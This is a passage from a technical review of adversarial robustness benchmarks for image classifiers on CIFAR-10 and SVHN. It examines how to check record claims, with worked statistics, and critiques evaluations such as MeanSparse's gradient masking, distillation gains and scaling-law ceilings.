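Digits are easier to classify than animals and vehicles, so a robust digit classifier might also be easier to train. Several papers trained the same network with the same method on both datasets, so we can compare their results at 8/255 fairly directly. The last column is robust accuracy on SVHN minus robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Attack | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | SVHN, clean / robust | Difference in robust accuracy |
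|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, TRADES (Ma and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps | 75.61 / 45.38 | 84.48 / 48.90 | +3.52 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (Yan and colleagues) | PGD, 100 steps | 84.56 / 44.72 | 93.72 / 45.81 | +1.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million older generated images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 87.33 / 60.73 | 94.39 / 61.09 | +0.36 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million newer generated images (Wang and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 91.43 / 63.96 | 95.19 / 61.85 | −2.11 |
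| WideResNet-28-10, 50 million newer generated images (Wang and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 92.27 / 67.17 | 95.56 / 64.01 | −3.16 |

Clean accuracy is higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 in every row. Robust accuracy is slightly higher on SVHN for the smaller networks and clearly lower for the best ones. In the last row, the SVHN network misclassifies fewer unmodified images (4.44% compared with 7.73%) but misclassifies many more because of the attack (31.55% compared with 25.10%).

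The overall records are about 74% or 75% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on SVHN, but with the same architecture and number of generated images, the gap is about 3 points. The CIFAR-10 records come from much larger networks, and researchers have spent far more effort on that dataset.

Generated images help less on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Switching from the older images to the newer ones raised robust accuracy by 3.23 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.76 on SVHN, possibly because SVHN has more original training images and less variety. Its networks may therefore be less limited by a shortage of data, although the dropout result of Yang and colleagues shows that overfitting still matters there. Image selection may also explain some of the gap, since Wang and colleagues kept only the best-scoring fifth of the generated images for the smaller CIFAR-10 set and did no such selection on SVHN. It can't explain the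 difference in the last row, where they used all the generated images on both datasets.

The images may limit robust accuracy more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can darken a light digit by 8 and lighten the dark wall behind it by 8, reducing their contrast by 16. If the contrast was originally 16 or less, the digit disappears. If it was 40, the digit keeps 60% of its contrast, but the attacker can use the same budget to draw a faint extra stroke that makes a 3 look more like an 8. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck has colours, textures and several distinctive parts, so removing one faint edge does less harm to recognition.

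The distances Yang and colleagues measured fit this account. The closest training images from different classes are less than half as far apart on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some digits have less room for error, though the gap is still wide enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist.

Neighbouring digits may also help the attacker. An attack may be able to make a network misread the 1 in 217 as a 7 by fading the 1 a little and sharpening the visible part of the 7, without turning the 1 itself into another digit.

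Contrast and neighbouring digits are plausible causes, but nobody seems to have measured how much either contributes. An evaluator could do this with little extra work by grouping the test digits by contrast, or by whether a neighbour is visible, and reporting robust accuracy for each group.

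## Deciding whether a new result is the state of the art

A result is state of the art if no earlier result of the same kind is better, so a reader first needs to know what kind it is. A ResNet-18 with 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be the best of its size and still be more than 20 points below the best network overall.

### Four kinds of record

Papers usually claim one of four records. The last column gives a score to beat for each, taken from the CIFAR-10 results above, under AutoAttack at 8/255.

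| Claim | What the compared results must share | A score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | dataset, norm, budget | 73.71 on RobustBench; 74.97 self-reported |
| Best without extra data | the same, plus the rule on training images | 57.15 without generated images |
| Best for this architecture | the same, plus the network | about 67.7 for a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images |
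| Best for this training cost | dataset, norm, budget, computation | 71.59 at about $2\times10^{20}$ operations |

"Without extra data" is ambiguous. RobustBench counts the 73.71% network as using no extra data because its image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Under a stricter rule that also excludes generated images, the record is about 17 points lower. A paper that claims the record without extra data has to state which rule it follows.

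Training compute is also easy to undercount. The $2\times10^{20}$ operations cover the classifier but not the diffusion model that produced its training images. If a small network learns from a large robust one, the total should also include the compute used to train the large one.

### A procedure

The checks below start with those that take a reader only a few minutes.

1. Decide which record the paper claims, and look for the best earlier result of that kind outside the paper's own tables.
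2. Match the dataset, the norm and the exact budget.
3. Match the training images, the network size and the computation.
4. Look for a run of the full AutoAttack set on the full test set.
5. If the defence blocks gradients, uses randomness or runs a long computation, look for an adaptive attack.
6. Check that clean and robust accuracy come from the same weights and settings.
7. Find out which images the developers used to choose the checkpoint and the settings.
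8. Check that the weights are public, so that other people can attack the network.
9. Compare the gain with the sampling error and with the variation between training runs.

The budgets must match exactly because accuracy falls steeply around 8/255. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at every whole budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Its accuracy fell from 54.11% at 7/255 to 49.12% at 8/255. A budget of 0.031 is 7.905/255, so using it instead of 8/255 raises accuracy by about half a point, and many papers claim improvements no larger than that.

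PGD cannot replace AutoAttack in step 4, because it can overstate how much a defense helps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang et al., 2026) adds a small module to a ResNet-18 that rescales its activations. The module raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD with 100 steps (from 47.51% to 57.01%), but by only 3 points under the stronger AutoAttack (from 44.28% to 47.28%).

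Step 7 matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a network's robust accuracy has levelled off, and its scores over the last 20 epochs vary around one value with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the 20 will on average be almost 0.4 points above that value. A developer who picks the epoch by its test score and then reports that score overstates the result by that amount on average. Picking the epoch on images held back from the training set avoids this.

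### Sampling error

The test set is a sample of the photographs that someone could have collected, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a network has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Robust accuracy | Test images | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10,000 (all of CIFAR-10) | 0.43 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 0.87 |
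| 64% | 26,032 (all of SVHN) | 0.30 |

The true value is within two standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time, so a score of 75% on CIFAR-10 means the true value is probably between about 74.1% and 75.9%. This range accounts only for the choice of images, not for the strength of the attack.

If two networks had been tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be $\sqrt2$ times that of a single accuracy, or 0.61 points. A lead would then have to exceed 1.2 points to be convincing, and few of the improvements in the CIFAR-10 record since 2023 are that large.

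### Comparing two networks on the same images

In practice everyone uses the same 10,000 images, which makes the comparison sharper. Some images are easy for both networks and some are hopeless for both, and neither group affects the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the old one does. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

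$$\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

For small gains this is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, so the precision depends on how many images the two networks disagree about. For 10,000 images:

| Images on which they disagree | Standard error of the gain, in points | Gain needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

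If two networks each had 75% robust accuracy and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 3,750 images, which gives the same 0.61 points as before. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the actual figure is usually below 0.61 points.

A reader can't work out $b$ and $c$ from two total scores, but could from lists of which test images each model still classified correctly under attack. Authors could easily publish these lists, since each takes one bit per image, or 1,250 bytes for CIFAR-10.

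### Variation between training runs

The paired comparison treats both sets of weights as fixed, so it can show that one network is better than another, but most papers claim that a *method* is better. The same method gives different weights in each training run, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. To support a claim about a method, the developers have to train several networks with it.

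Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.12 points between runs. If that holds elsewhere, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging three runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.10 points. Other networks and training methods may well vary more, so researchers should measure the variation in their own results.

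Variation between training runs and sampling error from the test set have to be estimated separately. Ten training runs tested on the same 10,000 images are all affected by whatever is unusual about those images, and a larger test set doesn't correct for a lucky training run.

### MeanSparse: a record that passed almost every check

Amini and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 from 73.71% to the record 75.28% without training the network any further.

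Inside the network, values are grouped into channels, each of which records where one pattern occurs in the image. Amini and colleagues take the values just before each activation function and compute every channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole training set. They then insert an operator that replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

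For a channel with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the operator with $\alpha=0.25$ changes every value from −0.05 to 0.45 to 0.2 and leaves a value of 0.46 unchanged. This erases small shifts near the mean. The idea is that values there are very common and therefore carry little information about the image, but an attacker can shift many of them slightly and let the effects add up.

The idea comes from a training objective that penalizes the network for every value that differs from its channel's mean. Solving part of that optimization problem gives a threshold of this shape. Amini and colleagues freeze a trained network instead of training with the threshold, because the threshold's derivative is zero near the mean, where most of the values are, and training would stall.

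One setting, $\alpha$, applies to the whole network, and $\sigma$ adapts the threshold to each channel. Gradient descent can't find the best $\alpha$ because the output isn't differentiable with respect to it. Amini and colleagues therefore try a range of values and look for the highest robust accuracy that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. These are some of their results for the RaWideResNet-70-16 of Peng and colleagues, attacked by APGD with cross-entropy:

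| α | Clean, test images | Robust, test images | Robust, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no operator | 93.27 | 73.87 | 93.44 |
| 0.15 | 93.27 | 74.40 | 93.69 |
| 0.20 | 93.26 | 74.52 | 93.75 |
| 0.25 | 93.24 | 74.74 | 93.71 |
| 0.30 | 93.17 | 74.63 | 93.49 |
| 0.40 | 92.88 | 73.90 | 92.48 |
| 0.50 | 92.37 | 72.37 | 89.76 |

The best value of $\alpha$ is 0.25 on the test images and 0.20 on the training images. Elsewhere in the paper, Amini and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 93.24% for this network, which matches the accuracy at $\alpha = 0.25$. Choosing $\alpha$ on the training images would have reduced the gain from 0.87 to 0.65 points, so the choice of images explains only a small part of the gain.

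The record claim does well on most steps of the procedure. The budget, training data, architecture and trained weights are all the same as for the original network. The extra computing time is small, since Amini and colleagues computed the statistics in under two minutes for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks they timed. Clean accuracy falls only from 93.68% to 93.63%. There is no new training run, so random variation between runs can't affect the comparison.

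Sampling error is also too small to explain the gain of 1.57 points, or 157 images. Even if the two versions disagreed on 500 images, the standard error would be 0.22 points, a seventh of the gain. So something in the modified network does make AutoAttack fail more often.

That leaves step 5, the adaptive attack. The operator has a derivative of zero for every value it replaces. If a channel's values follow a normal distribution, about 20% of them lie within $0.25\sigma$ of the mean, so each activation function blocks about a fifth of the paths a gradient could take back to the image. The attacker can still change the output through these values. In the example above, pushing a value from 0.44 to 0.46 makes the output jump from 0.2 to 0.46, even though the derivative at 0.44 is zero.

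Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients and that this could explain the gain against white-box attacks. To check this, they ran a black-box and an adaptive attack on a small network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The table shows those results alongside their standard results on the same network. All attacks use a perturbation bound of 8/255, and the APGD row combines the cross-entropy and ratio losses.

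| Attack | Original | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59 | 84.32 | 83.51 |
| Square Attack | 57.37 | 60.30 | 61.52 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56 | 53.89 | 55.50 |
| Adaptive PGD, 50 steps (stronger version) | 51.56 | 53.56 | 55.26 |
| APGD | 49.12 | 50.37 | 51.36 |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain why it does 2.93 points worse against MeanSparse at $\alpha=0.20$. But it is a much weaker attack than APGD on this network. The result shows that random search is less effective against MeanSparse, perhaps because the operator also removes the effect of many small random changes. An attacker who knows about the operator may be able to avoid this problem.

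The adaptive attack adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\sum_i\big\|m_i\odot(z_i-z_i^{\delta})\big\|_p^q.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^\delta$ are the values entering the $i$-th operator for the original and the attacked image. The mask $m_i$ is 1 where the operator replaces the original value and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty discourages the attack from using its perturbation budget to change values that the operator would replace. Amini and colleagues tried $p=q=1$ and $p=q=2$, and the better of the two lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points more than plain PGD at $\alpha=0.20$ and 0.24 points more at $\alpha=0.35$. They conclude that most of the improvement is real.

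The table doesn't support that conclusion. At $\alpha=0.20$, the adaptive attack leaves 53.56% accuracy and standard APGD leaves 50.37%, so the attack designed for MeanSparse is 3.2 points weaker than the one it was supposed to improve on. It also avoids the paths where MeanSparse blocks the gradient. The obvious alternative is to approximate the gradient there, as BPDA does, but Amini and colleagues didn't test BPDA.

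One of their other experiments suggests that the masking is only partial. They added the operator to a ResNet-18 with no adversarial training, and APGD still reduced its accuracy to 0.01% or less at 8/255. But a small amount of masking is enough to produce a gain of a point or two.

RobustBench's lower figure for the record network, 73.10%, comes from this missing test. With the test included, the record network is robust on 61 fewer images than the original network, rather than 157 more. The comparison with the original's 73.71% is reasonably fair, because the original has no such operator, so BPDA would not change its result, and AutoAttack already includes APGD. However, a difference of 61 images is too small to show that the operator does harm.

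MeanSparse holds the record for AutoAttack accuracy, but there is no good evidence that it makes this network more robust. Its other records are 87.28% for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 (up from 84.97%), 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. The same doubt applies to them until someone attacks those networks with BPDA too, which public weights make possible.

### A quarter of the test set and 40 steps

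The distance-based last layer that Wang proposed in 2026 seems to give an even higher score. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

These figures come from a shortened attack. Wang had one graphics card and used a fixed random quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB. Wang estimates that this raises scores by about 0.5 points, which is consistent with the results for the unmodified networks. One scores 74.1% under the shortened attack and 73.71% under the full one, and another, by Wang and colleagues, scores 71.3% and 70.69%. The 76.4% therefore isn't directly comparable with full AutoAttack scores.

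Subtracting 0.5 points wouldn't correct the result. The shorter attack nearly matches the full one on ordinary networks because 40 steps are almost enough when the gradients are reliable. The new layer builds its typical example of each class partly from the old layer's class predictions for the current batch, so the examples change abruptly when one of those predictions changes. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients.

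Wang responded by attacking two substitutes, the network with its old last layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and testing the resulting images on the real network. Wang then ran Square Attack directly on the real network. This is a serious attempt, and Wang had also redesigned the layer after finding that the apparent robustness of an earlier version, which relied on the batch alone, was an artefact. But images made on a substitute may not expose the real network's weaknesses, and 40 steps give the attack little chance to find them.

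When a network uses information from the whole batch, its prediction for one image can depend on the other images in the batch, so a score holds only for a particular batch size and mixture of images. In a test run the attacker alters every image in the batch, but a real attacker might control only one.

The 76.4% has a standard error of 0.85 points on 2,500 images. The gain of 2.3 points is about 58 images, and it is probably not due to chance, since both versions were tested on the same images. This justifies running the full attack on the full test set, along with a stronger adaptive attack, but it does not yet establish a record.

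### Half a point on a ResNet-18

In adversarial distillation, a small network (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of a larger robust one (the teacher). Papers on this method often report gains of about half a point on a ResNet-18, which is small enough for almost any laboratory to train.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search for two altered versions of each training image, both within the perturbation budget. One is hard for the student, and on the other the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class as on the original. The student learns to give the teacher's answers on the hard image. Their method, CGARD, reached 52.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.02% for AdaAD, the best earlier method in their table.

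CGARD classifies 44 more attacked images correctly than AdaAD. If the two students disagree on 1,000 images, that lead is 1.4 standard errors, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much results vary with training. On clean images, CGARD's accuracy is 82.96% and AdaAD's is 84.28%, so CGARD gets 132 fewer right. By the formula in the section on clean accuracy, CGARD gets more images right than AdaAD only if more than 75% of them are attacked.

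Step 1 of the procedure causes a bigger problem for CGARD, because its table leaves out an earlier method that beats it on both clean and robust accuracy. That method, AdaAD with an addition called IGDM, has 83.78% clean and 52.65% robust accuracy in *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by largely the same group. *CARD* uses a teacher with the same scores as CGARD's.

Baselines can also move by more than the claimed gains. Three papers from 2026 trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard methods and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 (clean accuracy, then robust accuracy):

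| Paper | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 85.04 / 44.28 | 84.02 / 46.98 |
| Li and colleagues, CGARD | 82.50 / 48.04 | 82.78 / 47.63 |
| Li and colleagues, CARD | 82.50 / 48.04 | 82.17 / 49.18 |

The two papers by Li and colleagues report TRADES baselines that differ by 1.55 points, more than three times CGARD's lead. Gonçalves and colleagues report a baseline for plain adversarial training that is 3.76 points lower than the others. Their module raises it to 47.28%, which is still below what Li and colleagues got from adversarial training alone, although the module's clean accuracy is higher. A gain over a weak baseline may only make up for poor training settings, so a reader should check what the same baseline scores in other papers.

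The case for CARD is somewhat stronger. After the usual distillation, it freezes the student, uses the student's predictions to improve the teacher for 20 epochs, and then trains the student for another 30 epochs with the improved teacher. On a ResNet-18 with the IGDM method, this raised robust accuracy by 0.17 points with one teacher and 0.45 with another, and clean accuracy rose slightly both times. The better student reached 53.10% robust accuracy.

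Each of those gains is too small to mean much alone. But Li and colleagues tested one cycle of CARD on CIFAR-10 with eight combinations of teacher, student and earlier method, and AutoAttack accuracy rose in all eight, by 0.32 points on average. If CARD had no effect and the tests were independent, accuracy would rise in all eight once in 256 times. The tests share teachers and starting points, so the probability of getting this result by chance is higher than that.

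The students in these comparisons also trained for 30 more epochs than their baselines. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the extra epochs on CIFAR-100 by continuing training with the original teacher. For one small student, a MobileNet-V2, the extra epochs alone gave 0.60 points of CARD's 0.85-point gain, although they lowered clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18, they gave 0.12 of 0.39 points. The improved teacher seems to help, but by a few tenths of a point at most, and confirming this on CIFAR-10 would require several runs with equal training time.

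## What limits the score, and what it does not measure

The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 is about 74% or 75%, and the highest possible score may be well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a maximum of about 90%, both by extrapolating from their training runs and by asking people to classify attacked images.

### Where the scaling law levels off

The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues used to choose network and data sizes also predicts what happens as both grow without limit. With their fitted values, the loss is

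$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $F$ is the FID of the synthetic images, which is 0 for perfect ones. The last term depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that more computation cannot lower.

A straight line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy:

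$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

Their record network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7. Its three loss terms are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, and their total corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, close to the measured score. The third term, the floor, makes up four fifths of the loss, so an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images of the same quality would reach only 84%. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise this limit to 90%.

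Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near this limit would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect images, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. By their formula, the best network for that much computation would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion images.

This is a very long extrapolation. The largest runs behind the formula took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, four billion times fewer than the extrapolation assumes. The floor is also an assumption, because the formula has a constant term built in. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in two other ways, one without such a term. The table shows the predicted losses and the accuracies that the straight line gives for them. The first two columns of results are for images with an FID of 1.76.

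| Fit | At $10^{25}$ operations | Floor with these images | Floor with perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in computation | 0.50 (88%) | none | none |
| Formula above | 0.61 (80%) | 0.56 (84%) | 0.48 (90%) |
| Formula that also models overfitting to poor images | 0.63 (79%) | 0.55 (85%) | 0.52 (87%) |

The power law predicts a lower loss at $10^{25}$ operations than the other two fits do even with unlimited computation. The training runs therefore don't establish that there is a floor, let alone one at 90%. It is safer to conclude that improving the score by scaling up current methods takes a very large amount of computation, since even the most optimistic fit predicts 88% with ten thousand times as much as the record network used.

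All of these runs used WideResNets. If the attacked images themselves cause the floor, it should be about the same for every architecture. Repeating the fits with vision transformers would test this.

### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if the attack changes some images so much that they no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the unmodified versions.

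On average, the people got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images right. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would also have got the other 7,371 right, as the network did, which gives a human accuracy of 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the 2,629 right, or 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

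Part of this rise comes from the method itself. The raters saw only images that the network had misclassified, so they could only remove failures, which always raises a score. Some of the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly may also have lost their original class, and a fair rule would remove those too. The human score rises for a similar reason, because the raters' own answers decided which images stayed.

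The attack didn't cause all of the human errors either. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unmodified ones, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unmodified images wrong. Roughly a third of their errors would therefore have happened without an attack. This isn't surprising, because the 2,629 images include the 632 that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and many of those are probably hard for anyone.

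The study also had only three raters, who were far from independent because they were colleagues of the people who designed it. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add to the estimate. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the study with independent raters.

The human estimate and the scaling law may agree partly by coincidence. The attack targeted the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks did. If that holds on CIFAR-10, human accuracy on the attacked images will fall as networks become more robust, so 90.46% isn't a fixed limit.

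*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already found that attacks on networks also increased the error rate of people who saw the images only briefly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the changes that fool networks do not fool humans, but they state this as background and don't test it. Their claim is true of most images in the human study, since 72% of the network's failures were valid by the raters' rule.

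Invalid images therefore seem to occur, but they explain at most about 7 of the 26 points that the record network loses. They may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after a ten-step training attack, but adversarial training still teaches the network to label it "horse".

### Missing data and overlapping classes

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* attributes most of the gap to too little training data. It shows how this can happen using artificial tasks in which a perfect robust classifier exists but may be impossible to learn. Each input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to classify every unaltered input correctly.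 An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function. If there are 64 times as many combinations of large features as training examples, the training set covers at most one combination in 64. The classifier can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. The paper splits the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered from the direction in which images vary most to the one in which they vary least:

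| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| first 16 | 72% | 43% |
| all but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

This supports Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from weak patterns that an attacker can reverse. A robust network has to rely on stronger patterns, which take more examples to learn. In the paper's experiments with provably robust networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255.

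This seems to conflict with the scaling law, in which the amount of data accounts for only a tenth of the record network's loss. But that amount includes synthetic images from generators trained on the same 50,000 photographs. These images may add less information than new photographs would. The floor's dependence on image quality fits this explanation.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues for a much lower ceiling, based on how much the classes overlap. It estimates that at least 25% of CIFAR-10 images can't be classified both correctly and robustly at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. But Huang and colleagues measured 89.71% accuracy under attack at 2/255. For both figures to be right, their attack would have to have missed failures on about 15% of the test images, so the estimated overlap is probably too large.

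Uncertain labels alone are weak evidence that the maximum achievable robust accuracy is low. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) reports that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. But the best ordinary networks correctly classify 99.5% of the unmodified test images, so the uncertainty rarely changes which label is most likely.

### Attacks in another norm

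A high score at 8/255 in ℓ∞ may be weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained WideResNet-28-10s on SVHN against attacks in one norm and tested them against attacks in three. The third norm, ℓ1, is the sum of the absolute changes. Its budget of 2000/255 lets the attacker change about eight values by their full range, or all 3,072 by about two thirds of a level each.

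| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 128/255 | ℓ1, 2000/255 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 92.8 | 46.2 | 30.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 93.9 | 49.9 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Carmon and colleagues' method, ℓ∞, extra images | 95.6 | 60.9 | 28.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.0 | 21.7 | 62.9 | 44.7 | 21.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
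| MNG-AC, all three norms | 92.6 | 34.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 34.2 |

In the last column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The three networks trained against ℓ∞ changes are all less robust to ℓ1 changes than the ordinary network, and among these three, the ℓ1 score falls as the ℓ∞ score rises. Choosing a network by the usual SVHN score would therefore select the one most vulnerable to an attack on a few pixels.

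The ℓ1 scores may be too high, because the ℓ1 attacks were probably too weak. An ℓ2 change of the maximum allowed size also fits the ℓ1 budget if it alters no more than about 240 values, so it would be odd for a network to have 77.2% robustness to ℓ1 attacks but none to ℓ2 attacks.

MNG-AC, Madaan and colleagues' method, picks one norm at random for each training batch and penalizes the network when its predictions differ across altered versions of the same image. It does best in the last column but scores 12 points lower in ℓ∞ than ordinary adversarial training, so it would look worse on a leaderboard for that norm.

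CIFAR-10 networks transfer better between norms. In the same paper, ℓ∞ training gave 44.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 55.0% under ℓ2 and 26.2% under ℓ1. The problem persists in newer networks, though. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network Wang and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ in 2023 scores 15 points lower than the one they trained for ℓ2.

*Generalist++* (2025) trains a single ResNet-18 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and reports AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.24% in ℓ∞ and 65.09% in ℓ2. Its "Union" score of 55.67% is the average of the two. As Madaan and colleagues use the term, union accuracy could not exceed 46.24%, the lower of the two.

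Norms also don't cover every change an attacker might make. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests CIFAR-10 networks on twelve kinds of attack, including recolouring, elastic warping and simulated snow. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, concludes that adversarially trained networks resist only the attacks they were trained on. The SVHN table suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because ℓ2 training also gives some protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

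### Other budgets

At a budget of 8 levels, an image counts as a failure if an attacker can get it misclassified with a change of 7 levels, and as a success if the attacker needs 9. A defence can therefore gain many points by raising the change needed from 7 to 9 on enough images, even if it does nothing for the rest.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of that change, then accuracy at every budget follows from a single set of attacks:

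$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

They computed such curves for 20 CIFAR-10 networks. When they varied the ℓ2 budget from the usual 0.5, 17 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. This is partly due to their choice of networks, only four of which were trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks. They also used 1,000 test images per network, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so networks several places apart may hardly differ.

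Under ℓ∞, the only two curves observed to cross above the usual budget belonged to ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 ranking at ℓ∞ 8/255 therefore seems to be a fair guide to the ranking at larger budgets. This is unconfirmed for the top of the leaderboard, because the 20 networks tested did not include the 2024 record networks.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an arbitrary budget. They divide the area under each curve by the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best network in the set for each image. The drawback is that the area extends to the budget at which even the imaginary defence fails on every image, so it includes the large budgets where attacks are most likely to change what people see. Publishing the curve lets readers decide which part matters to them.

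Developers can also train a network for a range of budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the training budget at random, with extra weight on zero, so that the network also trains on many unmodified images.

### Larger images

A method that ranks high on CIFAR-10 may not rank high on larger images. Madaan and colleagues ran the same methods on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, at a budget of 4/255. Among the methods trained without extra images, TRADES had the highest ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, about 4 points above plain adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet it came fourth, 0.9 points below plain adversarial training in robust accuracy and 6 points below it in clean accuracy. The difference in robust accuracy is no larger than the variation between runs, so the result shows only that TRADES lost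 its lead. It might also have done better with another value of β.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies by dataset. *VanillaBench* found a mean loss, relative to the same or a similar architecture, of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same image size and budget, so the number and similarity of the classes probably matter a great deal. On ImageNet the loss is 8.5 points, but at half the budget.

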